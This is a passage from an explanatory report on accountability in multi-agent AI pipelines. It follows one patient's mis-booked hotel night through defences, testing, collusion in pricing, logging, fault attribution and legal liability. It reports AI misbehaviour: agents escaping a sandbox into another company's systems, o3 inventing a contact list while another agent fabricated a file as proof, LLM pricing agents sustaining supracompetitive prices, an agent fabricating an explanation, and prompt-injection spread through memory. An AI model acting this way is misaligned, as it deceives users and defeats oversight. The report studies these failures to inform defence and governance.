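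*Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (Barrak, 2025) reports results closer to this less hopeful case. Three agents worked in sequence on multiple-choice questions. A planner proposed an answer, an executor worked through the question after seeing that answer, and a critic reviewed the result. Barrak tested eight combinations of GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The final column below is calculated from the accuracy rates Barrak reports.

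| Type of question | Answers | Wrong after the planner | Wrong at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standardised exams | 2,104 | 377 | 228 |
| Programming | 1,016 | 46 | 28 |
| Logic | 2,264 | 478 | about 436 |

The later agents reduced wrong answers by about 40% on exam and programming questions, but by only about 10% on logic questions. A question that is hard for the planner is often hard for the critic too, and seeing an answer already filled in may also sway the critic. In rare cases, the later agents made correct answers wrong. Newer models would probably make fewer mistakes at every stage, but that doesn't mean they would catch a larger share of those that remain.

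The full checking sequence also cost two to three times as much as a single model and took roughly eight to ten times as long. For Ana's appointment, reading the details back to the hospital's booking system would be cheaper and more reliable, because that system doesn't interpret the word "forward".

### What the defences stop and what they cost

A company that owns every agent in a chain can use all the defences below. If someone else owns one of the agents, some defences still work, but others need that party's help.

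| Defence | What it stops | Main cost | With someone else's agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separating instructions from data | Outside text that tries to choose the agent's actions | Some tasks fail | Works |
| Narrow permissions | Actions outside the task | Setup, and some refused requests | Works |
| Confirmation before irreversible acts | Mistakes and attacks that the user notices | The user's attention | Works |
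| Checks between stages | Errors and hostile text that the checker recognises | Delay and false alarms | Works for incoming messages only |
| Signed messages | Messages from a forged sender | A shared system of keys | Needs the other party to sign |
| Cutting off a faulty agent | Further harm from that agent | Interrupted work | Can block it, but not stop it elsewhere |

Separation gives the strongest guarantee against injection. In CaMeL, a design that researchers at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, one model turns the user's request into a plan before it reads any outside text. Another model reads the outside text but has no tools, and ordinary software controls where each piece of data may go. CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in a standard test, compared with 84% for an unprotected system. CaMeL can't verify the data, so a hotel page could still list a false price. It also works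 better for errands with predictable steps than for those where a reply changes the plan, as the hospital's reply did.

Narrow permissions limit the damage when other defences fail. In Paul and Nandy's tests, infrastructure that restricted each agent to the tools for its role blocked every attempt to use a forbidden tool and added no delay. Attacks through documents still succeeded 34% of the time, because an agent can do harm with the tools it is allowed to use. A list of permitted destinations is especially useful against leaks. Such a list could limit Ana's assistant to the hospital, the travel platform and the payment provider, cutting it off from an attacker's service. But such barriers can fail. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped a filtered test environment and operated inside the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, for days before anyone noticed.

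Confirmation fails if users approve requests by reflex. Anthropic's coding product can reduce the number of requests by showing users the whole plan at the start and letting them edit it before anything happens. Ana's assistant still needs to ask her at least once more, just before it buys the non-refundable room. The confirmation screen should take the date and cancellation terms directly from the hotel's signed offer, because a compromised assistant could write a misleading summary.

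Screening messages is fast enough to do at every handoff. Paul and Nandy's screening added 12 milliseconds per handoff, and its classifier raised false alarms 2.3% of the time. In *Share-Borne AI Virus*, a classifier checked text before an assistant saved it to memory. It flagged every infected entry from the main attack, but also 4 of 24 harmless entries that resembled instructions. Neither result shows how well screening would work against text designed to get past it.

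Paul and Nandy credit signatures and a record of each message's origin with cutting attacks between agents from 31% to 2.8%. Signatures alone can't explain such a large drop in attacks from compromised agents, because a compromised agent can sign hostile messages with its genuine key. The record of origin could help more if the receiver uses it to treat anything derived from a stranger's web page with caution, but the receiver has to trust whoever kept the record.

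Someone has to notice that an agent is faulty before they can cut it off. Paul and Nandy's monitoring system caught 84% of attacks that worked through the orchestrator, but it could read every message in the team. No one can see all the exchanges between Ana, the hospital and the hotel. If the hospital discovers that its booking agent has been sending out infected documents, it can shut the agent down and warn its patients, but it can't delete the copies in their mailboxes or clear their assistants' memories.

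## Testing agents together and watching the whole network

If no test includes a patient's assistant, the hospital could test its booking agent for months without discovering that it spreads infected documents. Reid and colleagues warn that agents can each pass their own tests and still fail as a system, because some failures arise only when agents interact. For example, the two copies of GPT-3.5 that blocked an emergency vehicle were each following the driving rules they had learned.

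Such failures can also take days to develop. Reid and colleagues describe a case from AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a chat and a file store. In mid-2025, while the agents were organising an event, OpenAI's o3 invented a contact list of 93 people. When o3 asked Claude Sonnet to look the list up, Claude Sonnet created an empty file with a plausible name. Other agents treated the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents searched for the list for four days, although people repeatedly told them it did not exist. A short test of o3 alone might have revealed its tendency to invent things, but not how other agents would respond to an invention.

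According to SIPRI, no framework requires AI companies to test their agents against one another's, or gives them a way to do so. SIPRI proposes neutral test environments where models from different providers can interact. A company can already buy access to a rival's model, but testing against the model alone leaves out the instructions, tools and data that a deployed agent uses, such as the booking data in a hospital's agent.

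### How many trials are enough

If 20 agent products are on the market, each can meet 19 others. Counting each pair once gives 20 × 19 / 2 = 190 pairs.

If a pair of agents fails with probability p on each trial, it completes n trials without a failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. That probability drops to 5% when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 300 trials without a failure, a tester can therefore be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 1%. At a 1% failure rate, 10,000 out of a million daily errands would fail.

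| What the tests cover | Combinations | Trials, at 300 each |
|---|---|---|
| Every pair of different products | 190 | 57,000 |
| The same, plus each product with a copy of itself | 210 | 63,000 |
| Every group of three different products | 1,140 | 342,000 |
| One updated product with each of the other 19 | 19 | 5,700 |

Some bad pairs would pass even the 57,000 trials. If all 190 pairs failed 1% of the time, about nine of them would still complete 300 trials without a failure. Lowering the limit to one failure in 10,000 would take 30,000 trials per pair, or 5.7 million altogether. Ana's errand needs at least three agents, and their makers may update them every few weeks.

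Spreading 300 trials at random over all the pairs takes less testing. If none fails, the average failure rate is probably below 1%. But any particular pair has a 21% chance of never being tested, so this method could miss a pair that fails every time. It makes more sense to focus testing on the pairs that meet most often and those that can do the most damage, such as an assistant and a seller of non-refundable rooms.

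The rule of three also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. Suppose a tester writes 30 messages about rescheduled appointments and runs each one ten times. If the assistant reads each message the same way every time, the tester has 30 independent trials, not 300, and the limit rises from 1% to about 10%.

### Five stages of testing

Reid and colleagues recommend starting with a few agents and a narrow range of actions in a closed environment, then adding complexity as trust in the controls grows. Ana's assistant could follow this approach in five stages.

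1. **Simulated counterparties.** The developer runs the assistant against programs that play the hospital, the travel platform and the hotel, as Magentic Marketplace does for shopping. The developer knows the correct date in every message, so software can mark thousands of runs. It can also create faults on purpose, such as a hotel that stops answering or two tools that return different dates. This stage finds common errors cheaply, but it can't find problems that the simulation's designers left out.
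2. **Adversarial counterparties.** People or models try to make the assistant leak data or overspend, and change their approach after each failure. They should also check whether the assistant behaves differently when it appears to be unobserved. Reid and colleagues describe a test that changes only a statement such as "no monitoring is active" and keeps everything else the same. A successful attack proves that a weakness exists. An unsuccessful one may only mean that the attackers ran out of time or ideas.
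3. **A closed trial with real stakes.** Volunteers let the assistant spend small sums, as in Project Deal. This can show that it misunderstands what people want or that they don't notice poor deals. It can't show how professional sellers would treat it, unless some take part.
4. **Limited release.** A few thousand customers use the assistant with a low spending cap and refundable bookings. The assistant now meets strangers' agents and requests that nobody planned for. But a few thousand users won't move hotel prices or overload a booking page, so the effects of mass adoption remain invisible.
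5. **Continued monitoring.** The developer watches for rare failures and for changes after any party updates its software. Monitoring covers real use, but it finds most failures only after they have affected somebody, and only if they appear in the developer's own data.

The order matters because each stage exposes more people to harm than the one before. After a serious failure, the assistant should go back to the simulations, with that failure added as a new case.

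### Prices that rise without an agreement

Some harms don't appear in any single transaction. If two hotels' pricing agents keep prices high, Ana's booking can be correct, authorised and within her cap, and she still pays too much.

In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) tested whether language models would price this way without instructions to collude. They first had GPT-4 set prices as the only seller in a market. In all three runs it came close to the most profitable price within 100 rounds, so it passed the single-agent test. They then had two GPT-4 agents sell competing products for 300 rounds. In each round, each agent received both sellers' prices and its own sales and profits from up to 100 earlier rounds, wrote notes for its next turn and set a price. The agents couldn't exchange messages, and neither was told that its competitor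 was a computer.

The experiment's demand formula gives sellers both an incentive to cut prices and a reason not to. Each unit costs 1, and the profits below are for one round.

| Seller A's price | Seller B's price | A's profit | B's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.92 (monopoly level) | 1.92 | 34 | 34 |
| 1.72 | 1.92 | 41 | 23 |
| 1.72 | 1.72 | 31 | 31 |
| 1.47 (competitive level) | 1.47 | 22 | 22 |

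Seller A earns more by cutting its price from 1.92 to 1.72, but once B does the same, both earn less than before. When both charge 1.47, neither can earn more in a single round by changing only its own price, so economists use that price as the competitive benchmark.

Fish and colleagues ran the market 21 times with each of two sets of instructions. Both told the agents to maximise long-run profit. One added that they shouldn't do anything that undermined profitability, and the other reminded them that a lower price than the competitor's usually sells more. Prices ended above the competitive level with both. They averaged 1.69, 15% above that level, with the reminder about lower prices. They were higher with the other instructions, sometimes above the monopoly level.

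In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2 and the instructions that had produced the higher prices. The average price was 1.79, 22% above the competitive level, and average profits were also 22% higher. If the hotels near Ana's hospital overcharged by the same proportion, her €180 room would cost about €148 in a competitive market.

The agents' notes, which often mentioned avoiding a price war, help to explain why. To check that the notes affected prices, Fish and colleagues returned to early rounds of finished runs, replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and let it choose again. It chose substantially higher prices. Asking an agent about its intentions is much less useful. When the researchers asked ChatGPT whether it would lead a seller to collude, it said it wouldn't.

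A test of two agents together can also miss the problem if it measures the wrong thing. A developer who looked only at profits would count these runs as a success. The test has to compare prices with a competitive benchmark, which is easy in a simulation but hard in a real market, where outsiders don't know the firms' costs. Agents can also avoid competition by dividing the market between them, as agents that sold several goods did in *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), and a search for matching prices could overlook this.

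### From simulated prices to real markets

The newest experiments show that much depends on how a seller deploys the model. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) used a market in which the cheapest seller gets every customer. Theory predicts that prices in such a market will fall almost to cost. Most conventional pricing algorithms did push them that low, though some needed up to ten million rounds.

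Bichler and colleagues connected language models to this market in several ways. In one, the model saw the raw history, including its rival's prices, and set a price in every round. When two of these agents competed, they kept prices high. In another, the model received a summary and issued new probabilities every 25 rounds, which ordinary software used to draw the prices. When two of these agents competed, prices moved towards the competitive level. When different kinds of agent met, one sometimes held a high price while the other sold just below it, which could keep both prices above cost.

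A regulator that inspected only the model and its instructions could therefore reach the wrong conclusion. Algorithms other than language models can also keep prices high. Two copies of UCB, a conventional learning algorithm, kept them near the maximum allowed.

There are good reasons not to apply the 22% to real hotels. The simulated market had two sellers, fixed costs and stable demand, and no new competitor could enter. Fish and colleagues acknowledge that it leaves out many real-world complexities and that they tested only one length of game. Sellers may also have a reason to abandon the instructions that lead to the highest prices, because an agent with those instructions earned less than a rival that had the reminder about undercutting. Prices in that pairing still stayed above the competitive level, but they might not in a market with many sellers and varied software.

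Other differences could raise prices. Real sellers' agents may be able to communicate, as could the agents that agreed on minimum prices in Anthropic's August experiment. Fish and colleagues report that Delta, Virgin Atlantic and Xianyu, Alibaba's second-hand marketplace, have adopted pricing tools based on generative AI. They also cite research finding that firms that adopted AI pricing increased their markups faster than others, though that research isn't specific to language models and those firms may differ in other ways. The simulations are strong evidence that language models can keep prices high without an agreement, but they don't show how much of Ana's €180 is due to this effect.

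### The same mistake a thousand times

Suppose the hospital tells 1,000 patients that it is moving their appointments "forward", and their assistants misread 1% of such messages. If the mistakes are independent, about ten patients get the wrong date, and 30 would be extremely unlikely. If every patient uses the same model and it always reads a given sentence the same way, one sentence in 100 misleads all 1,000 patients and the rest mislead nobody. The average error rate is the same, but a clinic can cope with ten patients coming on the wrong day, not 1,000.

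Using models from different companies helps less than it might seem to, because models often make the same mistakes. Kim and colleagues, whom Reid and colleagues cite, compared more than 350 language models and found that when two models both answered a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. If each question had three equally likely wrong answers, chance alone would produce a match a third of the time. The agents in AI Village came from several companies and still adopted o3's false belief.

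Agents can also cause trouble by **herding**, which means making the same reasonable choice at the same time. Suppose one hotel charges €120 and its neighbour €121. People would spread themselves between the two, because some prefer the breakfast or don't notice the difference. Thousands of assistants told to find the lowest price would all choose the first hotel. Its pricing agent would raise the price in response to the surge, and the assistants would all move to the neighbour, which would then raise its price too. Reid and colleagues describe this cycle for insurance and energy as a scenario, not something they have observed.

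The usual precedent is the flash crash of May 2010, when automated trading contributed to a fall that temporarily wiped about $1 trillion off the value of US shares. Those programs weren't language models, and hotel bookings are much slower than share trading. Even so, demand would be steadier if each assistant chose at random among suitable rooms within €3 of the cheapest, and Ana would pay at most €3 more. A marketplace can also pause automatic price changes after an unusual surge.

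Three products, Comet, Claude and ChatGPT Agent, produced more than 82% of the agent traffic that HUMAN Security recorded in August. Competition authorities often measure concentration by adding the squares of all the percentage market shares, which gives 10,000 for a monopoly. The listed products alone give about 2,600. US merger guidelines from 2023 treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated, although the traffic recorded by one security company isn't a market in that sense.

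Concentration makes the other problems in this group worse. If one popular assistant starts choosing one travel platform more often after an update, hotels that aren't on that platform could lose a large share of their bookings within days. Each customer might still get a good room, so nobody would complain to the assistant's maker. The hotels would see the loss in their accounts, but it would look much like a bad season.

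### What people can check

People can read only a small part of what agents produce, which limits human review, the usual answer to errors that software misses. In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found that by August, interactive agents at their own company were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. Even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents wrote. *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (Hochstein, 2026) gives the study's figures by department.

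| Department | Hours to read one week's output | Share of a 40-hour week |
|---|---|---|
| Marketing and communications | 12 | 30% |
| Legal, policy and trust | 26 | 65% |
| Finance and accounting | 43 | 108% |
| Engineering and research | 424 | 1,060% |

A week has only 168 hours, so the engineers couldn't finish even if they read nonstop. The estimate assumes a reading speed of 250 words a minute, and checking a claim or a piece of code takes longer than reading it. But nobody needs to read every intermediate step, and few companies use agents as heavily as Anthropic does. Its staff have responded by building tools to monitor their agents, including an agent that sorts other agents' requests for attention. This saves time, but an error by the sorting agent can hide an urgent request.

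Approval requests have a similar problem. Anthropic acknowledges that users sometimes tune them out when a task requires dozens. Its research found that Claude stops to check with users about twice as often on complex tasks as on simple ones, while users interrupt it only slightly more often. The user's control then depends heavily on how well the agent recognises when to ask. An engineer whom Hochstein quotes compares the agents to children who announce an unopened juice box as urgently as a bleeding finger.

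Reid and colleagues suggest limiting each reviewer's workload and letting software approve low-risk, easily reversed actions. They also recommend planting known errors to measure how many the reviewers catch. If a travel platform plants 50 wrong dates and its reviewers find 30, they are catching about 60%. If they also find 12 real errors, there were probably about 20 in total, and about eight got through. This method underestimates the number of missed errors if the planted ones are easier to spot than real ones.

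Reading a random sample of conversations works well for finding frequent errors. A reviewer who reads 5% of all conversations has a 99% chance of seeing an error that occurs in 100 of them, but only a 5% chance of seeing one that occurs once. Even a reviewer who read every conversation could miss that two hotels are matching each other's prices, because no single conversation contains the pattern.

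### Who can see the network

Finding such patterns requires data from many transactions, and several kinds of organisation each hold part of it.

| Who | What they can see | What they miss |
|---|---|---|
| Travel platforms and marketplaces | Offers, prices and sales on their own sites | Rival platforms, and what the hospital told Ana's assistant |
| Makers of assistants | Their own users' requests and their agents' messages | Other makers' users, and sellers' costs |
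| Payment networks | Amounts, merchants, times and refunds | Purchases on other networks, and offers that nobody accepted |
| Infrastructure firms such as Cloudflare | The volume and timing of requests to the sites they serve | Other sites, and what the users wanted |
| Regulators | Records that the law lets them demand, including costs | Records held abroad, and problems they don't know to ask about |

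If two hotels sell through different platforms, neither platform can compare all their sales. Anyone can collect the advertised prices and notice that they move together, but a trade fair or higher energy bills could cause that without any collusion. To tell the difference, an investigator needs the hotels' costs and ideally the notes their pricing agents wrote. Reid and colleagues suggest that a marketplace should require sellers to share monitoring data, and that it should watch for matching price rises and suspend the agents involved. Sellers have little reason to volunteer the data, because high prices benefit them, and a marketplace that earns a percentage of each sale may not monitor them closely either.

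Putting all the data in one place would give the best view of the network, but it would also create a record of Ana's illness, her travel and her spending. Most monitoring doesn't need all that data. To study hotel prices, a regulator needs the hotel, the night, the price and the time of each change, but not the guest's name. To detect a shared misreading, hospitals would only need to count how many patients using each assistant came on the wrong day.

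A hospital with three such patients would probably blame the patients. If fifty hospitals had three each, the total would be good evidence of a fault in one product, but somebody would have to add up the numbers. Reid and colleagues point out that public databases of AI incidents mostly contain dramatic failures that were already in the news, and that nobody collects the subtler ones that organisations regularly discover internally.

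## Reconstructing what happened after a harm

An investigator needs records from at least four organisations to explain why Ana lost €180 on a room she couldn't use. Counting the patients who came on the wrong day could expose a faulty product, but it wouldn't explain her loss.

| Record | What it contains | Who holds it | Likely problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's instruction | Arrange the visit, spend up to €400 | Assistant's maker | Ana may have deleted the chat |
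| New date in the booking system | Wednesday 14 April | Hospital | Part of a private medical record |
| Message about the change | "We are moving your appointment forward by one day" | Hospital, assistant's maker | The two copies may differ |
| What the assistant took it to mean | Friday 16 April | Assistant's maker | Often missing |
| Authority passed on | One ticket and one night, up to €250 | Assistant's maker, platform, payment provider | Doesn't specify the night |
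| Travel request | A room on Thursday night | Assistant's maker, platform | The platform may keep only the final order |
| Confirmation | Thursday 15 April, €180, non-refundable | Platform, hotel | None |

The assistant's interpretation of the message explains the loss, but the record of that interpretation is the one most likely to be missing, because the assistant never had to send it to anyone. Without that record, the hospital can still point to the correct date in its system, and the platform and the hotel can still point to a valid order.

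### Joining the records

Reid and colleagues warn that when agents belong to different organisations, each organisation can log its own side but may have no way to join its records to the others'. They propose that each participant keep and sign its own part of a common log. For Ana's errand this would take four measures:

1. The assistant creates a random transaction number and attaches it to every message. Each party copies the number into its own log and passes it on. Each step also has its own number and names the step it followed, so an investigator can work backwards. Trace Context, a W3C standard from 2020, does this for ordinary web services. An A2A task number isn't enough, because it covers the exchange with the hospital but not the hotel booking that came out of it.
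2. Each party signs and time-stamps what it sends. The hospital then can't deny having written "forward", and the assistant's maker can't alter the sentence. Clocks on different systems may disagree, so the links between steps are a safer guide to their order.
3. Each party makes its log tamper-evident by adding to every entry a hash, or short fingerprint, that depends on the entry and on the previous hash: hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, entryₙ). Changing an old entry changes every later hash. The log's owner could recalculate the whole chain, so it regularly sends its latest hash to the other parties.
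4. The assistant's harness records the values that the model inferred separately from those it received, and notes which message each came from.

A shortened trace of the errand might look like this:

| Step | Follows | Time | Logged by | Entry in transaction 7f3a |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 09:00 | Assistant | Instruction: arrange the visit, up to €400 |
| 2 | 1 | 09:02 | Hospital, assistant | Received: appointment on 2027-04-15 at 09:00 |
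| 3 | 2 | 11:29 | Hospital | Date changed to 2027-04-14 |
| 4 | 3 | 11:30 | Hospital, assistant | Received: "We are moving your appointment forward by one day" |
| 5 | 4 | 11:30 | Assistant | Inferred: new date is 2027-04-16 |
| 6 | 5 | 11:32 | Assistant, platform, payment provider | Granted: one return ticket and one night, up to €250 |
| 7 | 6 | 11:32 | Assistant, platform | Requested: room for the night of 2027-04-15 |
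| 8 | 7 | 11:33 | Platform, hotel | Confirmed: that night, €180, non-refundable |

The hotel confirmed the platform's order, which fits the date the assistant inferred. That date contradicts the hospital's record, and the sentence in step 4 is the only link between the two dates.

Reid and colleagues explain that a signature only commits the signer to an entry's accuracy, and that a hash chain can't show that someone failed to write an entry. Investigators can spot a message missing from the assistant's log if it appears in the hospital's, but the inference in step 5 has no second copy to compare. Nobody can add such a record after the harm, which is a good reason to build observability into agents from the start, as Mohanty (2026) recommends in *Governing AI Agents*. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Agents & Agency in the Internet Ecosystem* also recommends recording the scope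 of each authorisation, so that investigators can see how authority passed through a system.

### Cause and prevention

The trace shows what happened, but which step caused the loss depends partly on how a cause is defined. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, blame the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned failure into success. If the vague sentence counts as a mistake, the hospital is at fault under that rule. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, look for the point at which failure became inevitable, and if a later agent had the job of catching an error, they blame that agent for missing it. Under that rule, the assistant is at fault if its job included checking the date before buying a non-refundable room. Both rules are reasonable, but they can lead to different organisations being blamed on the same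 evidence.

An investigator can't tell from reading the trace whether a different act would have prevented the loss. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that a finished record doesn't show whether something caused the failure or merely occurred alongside it. The investigator has to restore the agent to an earlier state, change one thing and run it again.

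Suppose the assistant's maker restores it to the moment before step 4, then runs it 100 times with the original sentence and 100 times with "Wednesday 14 April". If the assistant books the wrong night 70 times with the original and never with the date, the wording raised the risk by 70 percentage points. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) uses this kind of comparison, running a step repeatedly and measuring how the outcomes change. *CausalFlow* (2026) uses a looser test that tries several replacements for a step and counts the step as a cause if any of them leads to success. Most steps in Ana's trace would count as causes under this test, since asking her or the hospital a question at almost any point would have saved the money.

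Restoring an agent exactly is hard. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a test system whose tools failed at random, and compared restored runs with the original. The restored runs diverged from the original in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when they failed 20% of the time. The restored copies all agreed with one another, so comparing only the copies would have missed the problem. The snapshots had left out the system's position in a sequence of random numbers, and including it removed every difference. This system contained no language model, and when an agent uses a model on a provider's servers, exact replay may be impossible, so investigators need many runs. The assistant's maker also can't restore the hospital's agent or the hotel's vacancies, and would have to simulate them.

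### Outcomes without a single faulty step

Ana's €180 loss required an ambiguous sentence, an assistant that guessed and a room she couldn't cancel. Removing any one of these would have prevented the whole loss, so attributing the full amount to each gives a total of €540. For steps that interact, *Causal Agent Replay* uses the Shapley value, a method from game theory. It adds the conditions one at a time, in every possible order, and assigns each the average extra loss that appears when it is added. Here the loss appears only when the last condition is added, and each comes last in a third of the orders, so each accounts for €60. These shares measure causal contribution, not how much each party should pay.

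Sometimes no single action is at fault. If two hotels' pricing agents keep matching each other's increases, each increase may be reasonable by itself, and Reid and colleagues conclude that such a harm can only be attributed to the participants together. Harm is also hard to trace to one step when an agent fails to act. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, replayed 596 failed customer-service runs and found a step that made the goal unreachable in only 66 of them (11.1%). In most of the rest, the agent stopped while it could still have finished the task.

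If someone asks the assistant afterwards why it chose Friday, its answer will be new text, which might give a plausible reason that played no part in the choice. Muse, for example, invented an account of how it got a user's messages. Text that the model wrote while it was working is better evidence, though Reid and colleagues caution that it may not match the strategy the model acted on. A recorded value is stronger evidence than either. If 2027-04-16 went into the calendar and the room request followed from it, the assistant acted on that date, whatever its reasons were.

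### How accurate automated fault-finding is

Reading traces by hand is slow. The three experts who labelled 184 failures for Zhang, Yin and colleagues needed about 84 hours, or 27 minutes per failure. Researchers have therefore tried to automate the work.

The largest test on long, naturally occurring failures is *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026), with 1,140 runs that average 156 steps. In one run, an agent planning a trip treated nightly lodging prices as the total for two nights. A later check corrected the budget for food and activities but not the lodging figure, so the error remained at the end. In *RecordRoute*, Duan, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to rank the steps of a failed run by how likely each was to be the faulty one. They tested it on both natural failures and failures that researchers had created by inserting an error.

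| Study | Failures | Right agent or role | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025 | 184 natural | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Chen and colleagues, agents' outputs only | 220 natural | 54% | 17% |
| Same, full records | 220 natural | 65.9% | 30.3% |
| Same, full records and reruns | 220 natural | 66.7% | 33.3% |
| Zhang, Feng and colleagues, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 1,140 natural | 51.1% | 24.1% |
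| Same method, GPT-5.6 Sol | 200 natural | 64.5% | 30.0% |
| Duan and colleagues | 6,257 with inserted errors | 85.1% | 88.5% |
| Same method | 218 natural | not tested | 27.1% |

Scores for identifying the agent at fault look better than they are, because some agents are at fault far more often than others. In *LongRCA Bench*, always blaming the agent most often at fault in each type of task would be right 40.3% of the time. Scores for identifying the step at fault can be inflated in the same way if faults tend to occur at the same point in a task. On Naagarajan and Streif's data, always naming the last step is right 67% to 96% of the time.

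Inserted errors are easier to find partly because they leave traces. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) examined 311 runs of a text-game agent from the collection of inserted errors that Duan and colleagues used. In all but one, the agent's written reasoning stopped at the faulty step, so picking the last step with any reasoning found the error 99.7% of the time. Models trained on these runs scored almost perfectly, but lost 31 to 99 percentage points when Xu and Gao added reasoning after the error. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 5 and o3, which had no such training, scored 56% to 59%. The results on natural failures are therefore the better guide to Ana's case.

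Low scores don't always mean that the software is wrong, since people also disagree. Two annotators who read the same run in *LongRCA Bench* chose the same step in only 40.3% of pairs. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, Kim and colleagues (2026) found that experts differed in up to about 60% of cases. For instance, one expected an agent to search the web first, while another accepted starting with code. They attribute much of the models' apparent weakness to benchmarks that allow only one right answer. When they sampled several answers from a model, the answers matched the range of expert opinion well.

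Newer models may do better, but they will still need the records. Chen and colleagues judged that at least 21% of the failures in the 2025 collection couldn't be attributed reliably from outputs alone, and outputs are usually all that one company sees of another's agent. For now, automated fault-finding is more useful for narrowing down the possible steps than for deciding which one was at fault. On 126 natural failures, the three steps ranked highest by Duan and colleagues' method included the labelled one 78% of the time, but these runs averaged only nine steps, and an ordinary text-search method reached 66%.

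### Keeping a full record private

The most useful records are also the most sensitive. When Chen and colleagues removed each agent's inputs, accuracy on steps fell from 30% to 19%. Such inputs can be private, like the referral letter and mail that Ana's assistant received. Removing the description of the system, which includes the agents' instructions, cut accuracy to 23%. Companies often treat these instructions as trade secrets, and a hotel would probably not want a guest to read how its agent sets prices.

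The cost of keeping a log depends heavily on how a company stores it. A model's input at each step repeats most of what came before. If every step adds the same amount of text, saving the whole input each time over n steps takes (n + 1)/2 times as much space as saving only the new text, or about 78 times as much for a run of 156 steps. A company can store only the new text, with a hash of the whole input, without losing any information. It still has to pay for security and for staff to answer requests.

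A shared transaction number has the same drawback as a permanent identifier, because the hospital and the hotel could use it to match their records. If the assistant uses a different number with each party, its maker controls the only list that links those numbers, and the maker may be at fault for the harm.

Sealed logs reduce these conflicts by preserving the evidence without letting anyone browse it:

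1. Each party encrypts every entry with a separate key and stores it. The assistant's maker does the same with the list of transaction numbers.
2. It gives the other parties a hash of each entry. It mixes in a secret random number first, because otherwise someone could hash every date in April and see which one matched.
3. It splits each key into three shares, one for itself, one for Ana and one for an independent dispute body. Any two shares can open the entry.
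4. If Ana complains, she and the dispute body open the entries they need and check them against the hashes. For trade secrets, the company and the dispute body can open the entry without her, and an expert can tell her only whether it explains the charge.
5. When the time for complaints runs out, the holders destroy their shares.

Sealing an entry prevents a party from rewriting it once the party knows what the dispute is about, though the entry may have been false when it was sealed. If the party has lost the entry, the hash still proves that it existed.

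In Ana's case, the parties could exchange the few lines of her trace that matter without opening anything else, and none of its eight lines contains a diagnosis. But an investigator looking into a prompt injection would have to see the full text that the assistant read, and nobody can tell in advance which errands will need that. It therefore makes sense to keep a short trace readable and store the full inputs under seal.

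How long to keep them is harder to decide. Ana found the mistake within days, but someone whose assistant slightly overpays for every hotel might take a year to notice, and by then the keys could be gone.

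## Deciding who answers for the harm

Even if every party opens its records, Ana still has to find someone who owes her the €180. The hospital can blame her assistant for guessing, and the assistant's maker can blame the hospital for its wording.

When many people contribute to an outcome, it is hard to hold any one of them responsible. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands in a 1980 article about government officials. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a 2023 OpenAI white paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, describes a case involving an AI agent. A user asks an assistant to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake. It buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan instead, and the user notices too late to get a refund. The model's developer could have made the model more reliable, the company that deployed it could have required approval for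 purchases, the user could have chosen not to let the assistant buy things, and the airline could have required a human's consent. Each can blame the others, and the one who pays may have had no reasonable way to prevent the purchase.

Shavit and colleagues conclude that at least one human entity, meaning a person, company or other legal body, should be accountable for every uncompensated direct harm that an agent causes. The principle doesn't specify which entity, and it leaves out indirect harms, such as the higher prices guests pay when hotels' pricing agents keep matching each other. To find the responsible party, the paper looks for whoever departed from agreed best practices, but this method identifies no one if everybody followed them and the harm still happened.

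A harm can go unanswered for four different reasons:

1. Nobody can identify the responsible party. For example, an unlabelled agent reserves all of the hospital's free appointments and never returns.
2. Everyone is known, but no one was at fault. The hospital's wording may be normal among its patients, and the assistant's reading normal elsewhere.
3. The party at fault has no money, or is in a country where Ana can't enforce a judgment.
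4. A contract has shifted the loss to the user.

### Ana's claims

If Ana lives in the European Union, she has six possible routes to her money. The details vary by country.

| Route | Against | What she must show | Prospects for the €180 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistake in the booking | Hotel | The hotel knew, or should have known, that the order was wrong | Poor |
| Consumer and travel law | Platform | A flaw in how it took the order, or that it sold her a package | Fair, perhaps for part of the price |
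| Contract for the assistant | Its maker | The service was worse than users can reasonably expect, and this caused the loss | Best |
| Negligence | Hospital | Carelessness, and a duty to protect her from financial loss | Poor in most countries |
| Product liability | Assistant's maker | A defect that caused injury or damaged property or data | None |
| Payment protection | Her bank | She didn't authorise the payment | Poor |

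The booking contract can bind Ana even though no human on either side saw it being made. In the United States, the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every state has adopted, expressly provides for this. European courts reach the same result through ordinary contract law. In 2012 Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled on a case in which an airline's system had accepted a booking where the customer typed "still unknown" as a second passenger's name. The court asked how a human recipient would have understood the entry, not how the software processed it. Under that test, the order for Thursday 15 April was an order for Thursday, because any human clerk would have understood it that way.

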